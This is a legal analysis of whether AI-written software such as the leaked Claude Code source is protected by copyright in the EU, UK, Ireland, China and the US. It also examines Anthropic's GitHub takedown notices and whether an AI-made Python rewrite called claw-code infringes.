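Two lower courts in the EU have refused copyright in AI-generated images. The first was the Municipal Court in Prague, whose 2023 decision Bird & Bird's *Czech Court denies copyright Protection of AI-Generated Work in First Ever Ruling* describes as very brief. FSFE reads the decision to mean that writing a prompt generally doesn't make somebody an author, while Novagraaf's *AI and copyright* suggests that more specific instructions could have changed the result. The case is weak evidence for either reading because the claimant had not adequately proved who gave the AI its instructions.

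Munich's local court gave fuller reasons in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026). The claimant had used AI to generate three logos for a personal website, and an acquaintance had copied them. The two had already argued about whether AI output could be copyrighted, and the court suspected that the lawsuit was motivated partly by academic interest.

The court considered one 1,700-character prompt equivalent to a written order to a human developer, because it asked for qualities such as "modern, minimal" and let the AI choose the shapes and most of the colours. For another logo, the claimant picked one of four drafts and then requested a series of changes, including different skin colours for two shaking hands and a more artistic bell. The court regarded these as minor or technical changes to a design the AI had already determined.

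The court accepted that prompting, even in stages, can be enough for copyright protection if the prompts' creative elements dominate the output so much that the whole object is the person's own creation. The claimant has to prove this, and neither the time spent on a prompt nor a paid subscription helps. According to an article on Mondaq, the US Copyright Office would have reached the same decision.

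The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and its test would be hard to apply to software. If an engineer shapes one part of a file and leaves the rest to Claude, the engineer's choices don't dominate the whole file. But the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that copyright also covers parts of a work that are original in themselves, so a German court could assess the engineer's part separately.

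Eva-Maria Strobel of the law firm Baker McKenzie suggests that vibe-coded software keeps its copyright if an experienced developer makes significant enough changes to the source code. This is safer than relying on the prompts to claim copyright.

### Italy's 2025 amendment

Italy's AI law, which took effect on 10 October 2025, revised the first article of the country's copyright statute, according to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain. The article now covers works that people create with the aid of AI, "provided that they constitute the result of the author's intellectual work".

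The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) interprets this as requiring a substantial human contribution. The amended sentence doesn't contain the word "substantial", so Italian courts will have to decide how much human contribution is enough.

The law firm Canella Camaiora applies the amendment to software and finds many ways for a programmer to contribute, including designing the architecture, choosing among Claude's solutions, rewriting code, organizing the files, testing and final review. This list seems generous, because it mixes work that changes the code with work that only checks it. The firm considers a prompt useful evidence mainly when the programmer also has records of later corrections and rewriting.

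The firm also relies on a 2023 order about digital art, in which Italy's Supreme Court held that using software to make a work does not rule out copyright. The judge must assess what the person contributed and what the tool did. The amendment probably confirms this approach without changing much, since Italy has to follow the directive on software. It should at least defeat any argument that using Claude automatically rules out copyright.

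Italian law may also restrict copying where there is no copyright. Canella Camaiora warns that slavishly reproducing a competitor's software can be unfair competition if it confuses customers or exploits the competitor's work. That could help Anthropic against a company selling a copy of Claude Code, but probably not against a hobbyist who posted the archive.

### Section 9(3) in the United Kingdom

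In Britain, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated literary works with no human author, which can include programs. It treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Copyright in these works lasts 50 years from their creation, whereas ordinary copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister responsible for the 1988 Act called it the world's first copyright law to deal specifically with AI. The government now thinks the author of a general-purpose AI's output will usually be the person who entered the prompt.

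In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), which concerned images in a video game, the High Court held that the person who devised the game, not the player, had made the arrangements necessary to create the images. A court could extend that reasoning to treat the company that built an AI model, rather than the user who prompts it, as the one who made the arrangements. The distinction hardly matters for Claude Code, because Anthropic built the model and employs the engineers who prompt it.

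Cherny's public claim that Claude wrote 100 percent of Claude Code would help a defendant against Anthropic in an American court, but in a British court Anthropic could cite it to show that section 9(3) applies.

Anthropic would have more trouble protecting a file that an engineer and Claude both wrote. It could claim ordinary copyright in the engineer's part. But section 9(3) covers only works with no human author, so it could apply to Claude's part only if a court treated that part as a separate work, and it is unclear whether a court would.

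A more basic doubt is whether section 9(3) can protect anything. Copyright protects a literary work only if it is original, and British courts now judge originality by a test inherited from the EU, which requires a work to express its author's own creative choices. A work without a human author can hardly meet that test.

The government acknowledges this contradiction but thinks a court is unlikely to hold that the rule never applies, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. That seems right. According to Mondaq, British courts used to base originality on the author's skill, labour and judgement, and a court might apply a similar test to computer-generated works. But no court has yet tested the rule on the output of a modern AI model.

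A defendant could also argue that American law should decide who the author is, because Claude Code comes from California. If an English court followed *Itar-Tass* and agreed, it might find that the code has no author, even though section 9(3) names one. This argument is speculative, since section 9(3) also helps determine whether a work has copyright at all, which is normally a matter for UK law.

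The rule may not last. The government consulted on it from December 2024 to February 2025, and 78 percent of the online respondents who addressed the issue opposed keeping it. OpenAI responded that repeal would not affect the company, because it does not claim copyright in its models' output. But of the roughly one third of respondents who answered a question about how repeal would affect their own organization, 41 percent expected some harm.

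In March 2026 the British government proposed removing the protection in section 9(3) unless evidence of its value emerged, and to keep monitoring its use in the meantime. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) calls removal likely but notes that the government has deferred the decision. FSFE still described section 9(3) as current law in August.

Repeal would affect code more than AI-generated music or video. British law gives sound recordings and films a separate copyright that requires no human creativity, but a program's text has no equivalent. Parliament would also have to decide whether code generated before the repeal, such as the leaked version, kept its protection.

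Ireland has nearly the same rule in section 21(f) of its Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000. FSFE considers it at odds with the general EU position. The conflict is especially clear for software, because the directive requires a program to be its author's own intellectual creation. Irish courts must interpret national law consistently with EU directives as far as they can, so section 21(f) is probably a weaker basis for protecting Claude's code than the British rule.

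### Chinese rulings on prompted output

Chinese courts have ruled both for and against protecting AI output, although commentators often cite China as a country that protects it. China has no statute on AI output, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Its court decisions don't bind later courts as American precedents can, although the National Law Review describes them as authoritative guidance.

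Chinese courts disagreed about AI-generated work before today's image generators existed. Managing IP's *China* describes a Beijing court's ruling that a work must be created by a natural person. The court refused to protect figures that software had generated for an article, but it protected the article's text. A Shenzhen court later found that a company had infringed copyright in a stock market article that Tencent employees had generated with a program called Dreamwriter.

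The best-known decision in favour of protection is *Li v Liu*, from the Beijing Internet Court. CMS's *Li v Liu, 27 November 2023* recounts that Li generated an image with open-source software and posted it online. Liu cropped out Li's watermark and used the image to illustrate an article. The court held that Liu had infringed Li's copyright, because Li had determined some of the image's details through prompts. Allen makes much the same argument about his 624 prompts, but the US Copyright Office has rejected it.

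Chinese courts have since become stricter. Asia Business Daily reports that a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect images made solely by entering prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property 2026* that claimants now need records proving their individual creative choices, and that a claim is weaker if the claimant cannot reproduce the same output from the same prompts. In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v Liu*, rejected a claim because the records were incomplete.

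A November 2025 decision from Shanghai's Huangpu District concerned a different question, whether copyright protects the prompts themselves, although Li, Wang and colleagues treat it as part of this trend. The National Law Review reports that the court held the prompts were only ideas because they were unordered lists of common artistic terms. According to McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, the court suggested that more elaborate prompts might qualify.

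AI-made work can still be protected if people contribute enough of the material. In a criminal case in Guangzhou, the defendants had screen-recorded AI-made short dramas and sold them cheaply. According to Mondaq, the court accepted that the dramas were protected by copyright because their creators had supplied original scripts and plot outlines as well as detailed prompts. The scripts made the copyright claim stronger than the one in *Li v Liu*, so the ruling is a weaker precedent for somebody who supplied only a request.

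### The same file under each law

No European or Chinese court appears to have ruled on AI-written code, so applying these laws to a program involves some prediction.

Suppose an Anthropic engineer sends Claude a 600-word request for a file that handles failed calls to the model. The request specifies which errors the program should retry on, how long to wait and when to stop. Claude chooses the functions, names, comments and layout, and writes 400 lines. The engineer accepts them unchanged, and somebody later copies the file in Europe, Britain and China.

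| Law | Likely result | What is settled and what is not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No copyright in the file | An author must be human; no court has applied the rule to a detailed request for code |
| EU, including Italy | No copyright in the file | The originality test is settled; its application to prompted code is a prediction |
| Ireland | Probably none | Section 21(f) is in force, but it conflicts with the directive |
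| United Kingdom | Copyright for 50 years, probably held by Anthropic | Section 9(3) is in force; whether such a file can be original is untested |
| China | Probably none, but a court could disagree | Recent rulings are stricter than *Li v Liu*, and all of them are about other kinds of work |

The American and EU results are similar for much the same reason. The request is detailed, but it describes only how the program should behave. The Munich court would probably compare the request to an order given to a human developer, and the Venice court would probably not count it as preparatory design material.

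The Chinese result is harder to predict. If Anthropic had kept the engineer's request and the session log, it would be in a better position than the claimant who lost in Beijing for lack of records. But Claude might write different code if given the same request again, and a judge could count that against Anthropic. A judge who followed *Li v Liu* might instead decide that the details in the request were enough for copyright protection.

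If the engineer had also chosen an original structure for the file and written the comments, Anthropic would have a better claim everywhere. In Britain, it would rely on ordinary copyright for those parts.

If the engineer had typed only "handle failed calls", Anthropic's case would be close to hopeless in the United States, the EU and China. In Britain it would be about as strong as before, because section 9(3) treats whoever arranged for the code to be created as its author, even if that person did not determine its expression.

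## Whether the takedown notices were valid and how a court could test them

Anthropic used section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to fight the spread of the leaked code. This 1998 law lets a copyright owner have a website take material down without going to court. Nobody checks whether the material is copyrightable before it comes down, so Anthropic's notice could meet every formal requirement even if the company has no copyright in the code.

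### One notice and 8,100 repositories

GitHub received Anthropic's takedown notice late on Tuesday 31 March, the day of the leak. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, the notice targeted a repository (a project's collection of files) that the user nirholas had posted, plus nearly 100 forks that Anthropic listed individually. GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories.

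Some reports described this as 8,100 separate notices. Jenkins used that number in a headline, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* repeated it. The text of GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* mentions only one request. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), also wrote of "a copyright takedown request". The 8,100 figure is implausible as a count of notices because Jenkins also reports that GitHub's total for all of 2025 was 2,661.

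The removal grew because GitHub links a repository and its forks in a network, so disabling one disables them all unless GitHub first splits the network up. In *A Better DMCA Process*, GitHub promises to do that for any fork a notice doesn't name. But networks of more than 100 repositories are hard to review in full, so GitHub may disable the whole network if the sender has reviewed a representative number of forks and states that "all or most" of them infringe as much as the original does.

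GitHub normally gives users about one business day to remove the files named in a takedown notice, but it skips that step when the sender claims that everything in a repository infringes. Anthropic made that claim, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and its lawyer also stated that the entire nirholas repository infringed.

Some of the disabled repositories contained no leaked code. Developers who had forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository on GitHub found their forks disabled, including one that contained only skills (instructions for the agent), examples and documentation. The nirholas repository was presumably in the same fork network as the public one, which would explain how the removal reached these developers.

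Cherny said the extra takedowns were "not intentional", and Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake". PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reported that Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks. Anthropic asked GitHub to restore the rest. Jin's rewrite, claw-code, was still online at the end of April.

GitHub has kept the network rule. Van der Sar, in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, describes a November 2026 notice that listed four files from a tool for unlocking an app's paid features. The notice affected 102,000 repositories, more than twice as many as all of GitHub's takedowns affected in 2025.

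### How the 2025 notices compare

Anthropic had used the same statement about forks in March 2025, a year before the leak, when it asked GitHub to remove a repository called dnakov/claude-code and listed about 190 forks (Anthropic, 2025). GitHub removed 438 repositories, a little over twice the number listed. In 2026 it removed more than 80 times the number Anthropic listed that year.

A second notice that month concerned OpenAGI, a coding assistant whose developer said it was built from TypeScript extracted from Claude Code. This time Anthropic (2025) named all the known forks, and GitHub removed only 15 repositories.

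Anthropic described the copyrighted work briefly in both notices, as "our original work" in one and as work "developed by Anthropic, PBC" in the other. It didn't say which parts people had written, and GitHub's form included no question about this.

That omission hardly mattered in March 2025. Cherny was still typing most of his own code that spring, so Anthropic could be confident that people had written a lot of the program. A year later he had typed none for months, so an employee who called the code Anthropic's copyrighted work was making a much more debatable claim, even in the same words.

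### What the sender has to swear

Section 512(c)(3) requires a takedown notice to include:

- a signature and contact details;
- the copyrighted work and the location of the allegedly infringing material;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law has authorized the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner of the right at issue.

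Under the statute, the sender of a takedown notice swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorized to act for the owner. They need only a good-faith belief that the use infringes. GitHub's form is stricter, because the sender also swears under penalty of perjury that the information in the notice is accurate. GitHub warns that this oath covers the statement about "all or most" forks.

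If no human wrote the leaked code, it has no copyright owner, and the sworn statement was wrong. But a wrong statement is perjury only if the person swearing to it doesn't believe it. Goldman (2025) says in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* that nobody has ever been prosecuted for perjury for falsely claiming ownership in a takedown notice.

The sender of a takedown notice doesn't have to prove authorship, explain how the work was created or register the work first. GitHub tells senders to confirm for themselves that they own the copyright to an original work. It then checks whether the notice is complete and leaves the merits to the parties. GitHub says that publishing a notice in its archive implies no judgment about the sender's claims.

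A host has good reasons not to investigate authorship. Under section 512, a host that removes material promptly after a proper notice isn't liable for its users' infringement, which GitHub says can cost up to $150,000 for a single claim. If GitHub had left the archive online because of Cherny's statements and a court had later found human authorship in it, GitHub could have lost that protection. A host also isn't liable for removing lawful material in good faith.

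GitHub is more careful when somebody complains that a project bypasses technical protections. Its legal and technical experts review each complaint, and it leaves the project online if they can't tell whether the complaint is valid. GitHub could review authorship in a similar way, but it would need records that only Anthropic has.

Jenkins objects that this system presumes infringement without a judge considering it, and mentions a proposal from developers that senders pay a refundable deposit. A deposit might discourage careless notices from small claimants, but the cost would be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size.

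Anthropic's claim was probably right for the 97 repositories that remained under the notice, since even a thin copyright in the program would cover a full copy. Forks of the public repository that contained none of the leaked code did not infringe, no matter who wrote Claude Code, because GitHub's terms let users fork public repositories.

### Liability for a false notice

Under section 512(f), the sender of a takedown notice is liable only for *knowingly* making a material misrepresentation that something infringes. Anyone harmed by the removal can then recover damages and legal fees. The knowledge requirement makes the law more lenient than the writer Gergely Orosz suggested when he said it was neither acceptable "nor legal" to file a takedown against something that breaks no copyright.

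The leading case is *Lenz v. Universal* (2016). Stephanie Lenz had posted a 29-second video of her children dancing to a Prince song, and Universal had YouTube remove it. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But if an owner honestly concludes that the use isn't fair, a court can't impose liability just because it finds the conclusion unreasonable.

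Under *Lenz*, wilful blindness counts as knowledge, so a sender who deliberately avoided finding out whether the use was lawful can still be liable. The sender must also have believed it highly probable that the use was lawful, so failing to investigate isn't enough on its own.

Other courts have taken a similar approach. In a 2025 opinion, the federal court for the Southern District of New York said that a copyright holder who subjectively believes the material infringes is not liable. Loeb & Loeb's *Mishiyev v. UMG Recordings, Inc* (2024) describes a court that treated failure to consider fair use as a misrepresentation but accepted a good-faith belief as a complete defence.

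A recent dispute shows how careless a sender can be and still meet this standard. Channel 781, a group of citizen journalists, had used short excerpts from WCAC's recordings of public meetings. The court noted that the WCAC employee who sent the takedown notices hadn't considered several relevant facts, but it still ruled for WCAC, according to *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) by EFF, a digital rights group. EFF plans to appeal.

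### Whether doubts about authorship are enough

*Lenz* concerned fair use, not whether the work was protected by copyright. The closest case on that point is *Leszczynski v. Kitchen Cube*, in which a man sent takedown notices while the Copyright Office was still considering his application, which it later rejected. According to *sending DMCA notices about uncopyrightable work might be willful blindness, or not* (Tushnet, 2025), the court held that what he learned afterwards could not turn his earlier statements into knowing misrepresentations, and that he had no duty to withdraw the notices.

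The same reasoning would protect Anthropic if a court ruled next year that Claude Code has no human author. A court would still judge the notices by what Anthropic believed on 31 March 2026. Anthropic would have much less of an excuse if it sent new notices about the same code after such a ruling.

The evidence in *Leszczynski* could support a claim of wilful blindness, so the court sent the matter to trial. The trial never took place, according to Goldman's *512(f) Claim Sent to Trial (Which Didn’t Happen)* (2025).

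A 2025 ruling in *Ningbo Yituo v. GoPlus* could help Anthropic more. The court said section 512(f) "does not address a misrepresentation as to authorship or ownership". On that reading, Anthropic could not be liable under 512(f) for wrongly presenting itself as the owner. But in *SPFPA v. Maritas* (2024), a Michigan court imposed liability on senders who had no copyright interest in any of the material (Goldman, 2026, *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive*).

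A defendant could also distinguish *GoPlus*. When one company falsely claims to own another's drawing, copying the drawing may still infringe someone's copyright. But nobody holds a copyright in a file that no human wrote, so a takedown notice against a copy of it would be wrong about infringement as well as ownership.

Even if a court accepted that argument, the plaintiff would still have to prove what Anthropic believed. By March 2026 the company's lawyers could have read *Thaler*, the Copyright Office's report and their colleagues' boasts, and still believed that engineers had written some of the 512,000 lines or arranged the rest. No court had rejected that position for software. Without an internal message admitting that the code had no human author, a claim based on doubts about authorship would probably fail.

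Developers with forks of the public repository have a better argument, and it doesn't depend on who wrote Claude Code. In the standard statement about forks, the sender claims to have reviewed a representative number of them. If Anthropic's lawyer made that statement without opening any forks, or after seeing that many contained no leaked code, a court could find a knowing misrepresentation. "A communication mistake" would be a good defence if the lawyer had meant the notice to cover only the listed forks.

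The developers would have little money to gain, since Anthropic soon withdrew the claims against them. Under *Lenz*, they could sue for nominal damages without proving a financial loss. State law may not help them. Goldman describes a Florida case in which the court rejected a claim for interfering with business because the copyright owner was exercising a legal right when it sent notices to Amazon.

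### From a counter-notice to a lawsuit

A user who wants removed material back can send a counter-notice. The user must swear that they believe in good faith that the host removed it by mistake or misidentification, provide a name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. GitHub gives a notice from someone who doesn't hold the copyright as one example of a mistake, so a user could argue that no one holds a copyright in Claude's code.

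The host must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after it receives the counter-notice, unless the sender of the takedown notice notifies it of a lawsuit to stop the infringement. If the owner of one of the 96 forks had sent a counter-notice on Wednesday 1 April, GitHub would have had to restore the fork between 15 and 21 April unless Anthropic sued. Without a lawsuit, the code would have been restored before any court considered its authorship.

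Sending a counter-notice is risky because users may have to defend themselves in an unfriendly court and could face a 512(f) claim, as Goldman explains in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* Many who understand these risks might rationally accept a bogus takedown. For example, a hobbyist who had copied the archive out of curiosity would have little reason to give Anthropic a home address and risk a lawsuit.

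Users whose forks contained no leaked code could send counter-notices with the least risk and without having to argue about authorship, but they had no reason to send them once Anthropic withdrew the notices against them. Instead of sending a counter-notice, a user who posted the leaked files could sue first and ask a court to declare that posting them did not infringe copyright, but that would be expensive.

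Anthropic has reasons to avoid a test case too. A ruling that most of Claude Code has no copyright would let competitors copy those parts openly, whereas Anthropic can use takedown notices to remove copies without risking such a ruling. Two weeks after the leak, Ball wrote that the code might lead to a precedent, but thought Anthropic might prefer not to pursue one. GitHub publishes any counter-notices it receives in the same archive as the original notice.

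### Why Anthropic would need to register

Copyright exists without registration, but section 411(a) of the Copyright Act requires the owner of a US work to register it, or have the Copyright Office refuse registration, before suing for infringement. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court held that applying isn't enough. The Office usually takes longer than 14 business days to decide, although it offers a faster service for people about to sue. An unregistered owner who receives a counter-notice therefore has to act quickly.

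If the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register Claude Code, Anthropic could sue anyway after notifying the head of the Office. The Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* explains that the head could then join the lawsuit to defend the refusal. Such a lawsuit would probably be the most direct way to get a ruling on whether copyright protects AI-written software.

The date of registration also affects what a claimant can recover. Under section 412, owners generally can't get statutory damages (amounts a court may award without proof of loss) or legal fees for infringement that began before they registered. They can still get both if the infringement began after the work was first published and they registered within three months of that publication.

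Whether the leak counted as publication therefore matters. If it did, and the code had not been published before, Anthropic had until the end of June 2026 to register and keep these remedies against people who copied the code after the leak. If the code was still legally unpublished, registering in June would not have restored them for copying that began in April. Anthropic would then have to prove its losses or the copier's profits. It might recover very little from somebody who posted the archive for free, though a court could still order that person to stop. The Copyright Office's public catalogue lists completed registrations.

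### Disclosing Claude's share

An application to register Claude Code would have to exclude the AI-generated parts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in *Allen*, defends this requirement as consistent with the Copyright Act. The law firm Finnegan warns that the Office can cancel a registration if the applicant leaves AI-generated material in the claim, and that other parties can challenge the registration's validity.

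It would be safer for Anthropic's copyright registration application to claim only the text its engineers wrote and their arrangement of the files, and exclude the code that Claude generated. But anyone the company sued could then quote the public record to show that it doesn't claim copyright in much of its own program. Claiming the whole program would avoid that admission but leave the registration open to attack.

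Under section 411(b), an inaccurate application invalidates a registration only if the applicant included the information knowing it was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known of the error. Winston & Strawn's *What You Don’t Actually, Subjectively Know Can’t Hurt You* explains that the Office generally takes applications at face value, so a challenge usually comes later, in court.

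In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court decided what "knowing" means. Unicolors had registered 31 fabric designs together, although it had not published them in the way a joint registration required. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Holds that Mistakes of Both Law and Fact Can Excuse* reports that the Court ruled 6–3 that a registration can survive an honest mistake about either law or fact.

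If Anthropic registered the whole program without mentioning Claude, it could hardly claim not to know that Claude had written most of the recent code. It might say it honestly believed its engineers were the authors because they had directed Claude, much as Allen argues about his picture. Under *Unicolors*, that belief could save the registration even if it was legally wrong. But the Court also said that judges need not accept every claim of ignorance, and Anthropic would have to explain why it ignored the Office's published instructions on AI.

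When a party properly challenges a registration under section 411(b), the judge must ask the Copyright Office whether it would have refused the registration had it known of the error. In a dispute over a builder's brochure, the court asked on 8 January 2026 and the Office answered on 23 March, more than ten weeks later, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights* (2026).

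A registration certificate obtained within five years of first publication is presumptive evidence that the copyright is valid. If Anthropic's registration survived, the defendant would therefore have to produce evidence against validity, and Cherny's statements would be an obvious choice.

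## Whether translating leaked code with AI infringes copyright

Anthropic's takedown notices removed copies of the leaked files but left claw-code, Sigrid Jin's Python rewrite, online. A copyright owner controls translations of a work as well as exact copies, and can send takedown notices for infringing translations too. The writer Gergely Orosz argued that a Python rewrite is instead a new work, which infringes no copyright and can't be removed with a takedown notice. He is right if claw-code took only Claude Code's ideas.

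### How Jin made claw-code

Jin (2026) wrote in the README, the project's introductory page on GitHub, that he woke at 4 a.m. on 31 March to many messages about the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action just because he had the code on his computer. He then "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and published the result before sunrise.

OpenAI's Codex did the rewrite through oh-my-codex, a program that coordinates Codex agents. Jin said the session started with reading the original's structure and ended with a working set of Python files and tests. According to Jenkins, Elon Musk's AI company xAI also gave Jin credit for its Grok model, which Jin said had greatly helped with the rewrite.

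Jin called the result a clean-room rewrite, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that he had studied the leaked code to understand how it worked. In a clean-room rewrite, the people who write the new code never see the old code. If Anthropic sued, Jin could hardly argue that any close resemblance was a coincidence.

The project also seems to have included the leaked files at first. Jin said that after considering the legal and ethical questions, he did not want the "exposed snapshot" to remain the main source code in the repository. If he did publish the snapshot, he copied the code verbatim, and Anthropic could sue over that copying regardless of how a court ruled on the rewrite.

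The first Python version was much smaller than some accounts suggest. Its README, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), lists only eight files in the main Python folder and acknowledges that they cannot yet replace the original. Several of them just catalogue commands and tools or print a summary of the port. Freire, however, writes that the AI translated the entire codebase, and a blog post, *When AI-Written Code Gets Rewritten by AI*, says it did so in two hours. The README instead gives two hours as the time the project took to collect 50,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks).

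This version did reproduce the original's outline. Jin wrote that it mirrored the leaked archive's top-level files, the names of its main subsystems, and its lists of commands and tools. Developers could run a "parity audit" that compared the Python files with a copy of the archive on their own machine. Anthropic could cite that audit as evidence that Jin was aiming for a close match.

Jin soon moved the project to Rust, another programming language. Instructkr's *Claw Code* says that an AI agent called Sisyphus built the entire Rust version. ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) reports that the project had more than 193,000 stars and 109,000 forks by June 2026. Its maintainers no longer present it as a serious product, and in *Claw Code* (2026) they call it a "museum exhibit" that AI agents develop and maintain "with no human intervention".

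Jin's README and the page for the Rust version of *Claw Code* both disclaim ownership of the original Claude Code source. The creators also say that claw-code was developed independently and contains no Anthropic files, heise online reports. Jenkins quotes their statement that "independent code audits" confirm this, but notes that the claim remains legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs.

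These disclaimers would not help Jin much in court. Selling photocopies of a novel is infringement even if the real author's name is on the cover. An audit that checks only for Anthropic's files could also miss a copied structure or a translated passage.

### Why a new programming language is no defence

The Copyright Act's first example of a derivative work is a translation. A French translation of an English novel may share almost no words with the original, but it keeps the scenes, the dialogue and the order of events. The translator therefore needs permission, however much skill the translation took.

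Courts have applied the same idea to programs. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a dental laboratory had commissioned software to run its business, and one of its owners later wrote a version in BASIC for personal computers. The original was in a different language, so the lines of code did not match, but the Third Circuit still found infringement because the owner had copied the original's structure.

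*Atari v. Nintendo* (1992) is closer to claw-code. Nintendo's game console contained a program that locked out unauthorized cartridges. Atari's lawyers got the source code from the Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari needed it for a lawsuit. Atari then wrote its own program to open the lock, using a different language and a different processor. The Federal Circuit, applying Ninth Circuit law, still held that Nintendo would probably win, partly because Atari had reproduced features of Nintendo's program that weren't needed to open the lock.

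But not every program based on another is a derivative work in the legal sense. The Ninth Circuit held in *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a dispute over the film *E.T.*, that a work is derivative only if it substantially copies the earlier one. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2024), it held that a program built to work with Oracle's software is derivative only if it incorporates some of Oracle's work, either literally or less directly, for example by copying the software's structure.

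Anthropic would therefore have to prove that Jin copied from Claude Code, which he has largely admitted, and that claw-code is substantially similar to Claude Code in its protected expression. Freire thinks Anthropic could argue that a rewrite with the same architecture infringes even if it contains no copied lines, but he thinks this would be harder to prove than a claim against an exact copy.

Jenkins also asks whether section 117 of the Copyright Act might protect claw-code for the sake of interoperability, the ability of programs to work together. This seems unlikely. Section 117 lets the owner of a copy of a program adapt it when that is an essential step in using it on a machine. But the owner may not pass the adaptation on to others without the copyright owner's permission, and Jin made his available to everyone.

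### Computer Associates v. Altai

The *Whelan* court protected too much because it treated the program's general purpose as its only idea and nearly everything else as expression. A program with one purpose can contain hundreds of smaller ideas. The Second Circuit proposed a better method in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), which involved a program that a company had first copied and then rewritten.

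Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests into a form that each of IBM's operating systems could handle, so the rest of the program could run unchanged on any of them. Altai sold a competing scheduler and wanted the same flexibility. It hired a Computer Associates programmer, Arney, who took copies of ADAPTER's source code with him without telling Altai. He used them to write a similar component, OSCAR, about 30 percent of which came from ADAPTER.

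Altai's management learned of the copying only when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai kept Arney off the rewrite and had eight other programmers replace the copied parts, working from a description of what OSCAR had to do. They finished within months. Altai then sold only the new version and offered it free to existing customers.

The trial court awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for the copied version, and Altai did not appeal that part of the decision. On appeal, Computer Associates argued that the rewritten version's structure was still too similar to ADAPTER's, even though its lines of code were different.

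To decide, the Second Circuit set out three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The court describes the original program at several levels of detail, from the individual instructions up through the modules and how they interact to the program's overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, the court removes whatever copyright does not protect. This includes choices that efficiency dictates, choices that outside factors dictate (such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs, or standard industry practice), and material from the public domain.
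3. **Comparison.** The court asks whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how important that material is to the original program as a whole.

The court held that the rewritten OSCAR did not infringe ADAPTER's copyright. Hardly any of its code matched ADAPTER's. Both programs had to use many of the same operating system services because they did the same job on the same machines. Most of the similar parameter lists (the items of information that one part of a program passes to another) were in the public domain or followed from what the programs had to do, and the remaining few were not enough for infringement. The overall organization was also similar, but the trial judge had found it simple and obvious to anybody who knew how such programs worked.

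The two versions of OSCAR show that a company can replace an infringing program with a lawful one that does the same job. But a lawful rewrite does not excuse earlier copying, and Altai still had to pay for the first version. If Jin published the leaked files, a lawful rewrite would not excuse that either.

### How the Ninth Circuit compares programs

A lawsuit over claw-code would probably take place in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rules apply. That court endorsed the Second Circuit's approach to software in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), but it has its own two-part test for substantial similarity.

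Under the extrinsic test, the court removes the unprotected elements of the two works and compares the specific elements that remain, often with the help of experts. This is much like *Altai*'s filtration and comparison steps. A judge can dismiss the case at this stage if too little protected material matches. Under the intrinsic test, a jury decides whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the two works substantially similar as a whole.

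The intrinsic test suits films and songs better than source code, because most people have no impression of how a program's code reads. It also carries a risk for Jin, because jurors could react to the two programs' shared commands and behavior, even though those similarities are largely functional.

How much similarity Anthropic must show also depends on how much creative choice went into the protected material. In *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994), a case about the graphical design of Windows, the Ninth Circuit required Apple to show that the two designs were virtually identical because few of their shared elements were protected.

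### One module under the test

Suppose Claude Code contains a 300-line TypeScript module that prompts the user for permission before Claude Code runs a risky command. An Anthropic engineer typed all but one routine. The module sorts 120 rules about dangerous commands into nine groups by what the user would lose from a mistake, such as an hour's work or a month's salary. The grouping doesn't affect how the module behaves. The module also contains forty warnings written in a dry, joking style.

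A developer gives the module to an AI and asks for a Python version. The result contains none of the original TypeScript lines, but it works the same way and keeps the English warnings.

| Element | In the Python version | Result of filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before a risky command | Same | Removed, because it is an idea |
| Checking the command before running it | Same | Removed, because the reverse order would defeat the purpose |
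| The request to the operating system | Adapted to Python | Removed, because the operating system dictates it |
| A routine that splits a command into words | Translated | Removed, because it came from the public domain |
| The nine groups of rules | Same | Kept, because many other groupings would have worked |
| The forty warnings | Identical | Kept, because the engineer could have worded them in many ways |

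The first four similarities are irrelevant. Anthropic's case is based on the last two, and the warnings support it much more strongly because the AI copied them without translating them. The developer could remove most of the legal risk by writing new warnings and regrouping the rules, and users would still get the same protection from risky commands.

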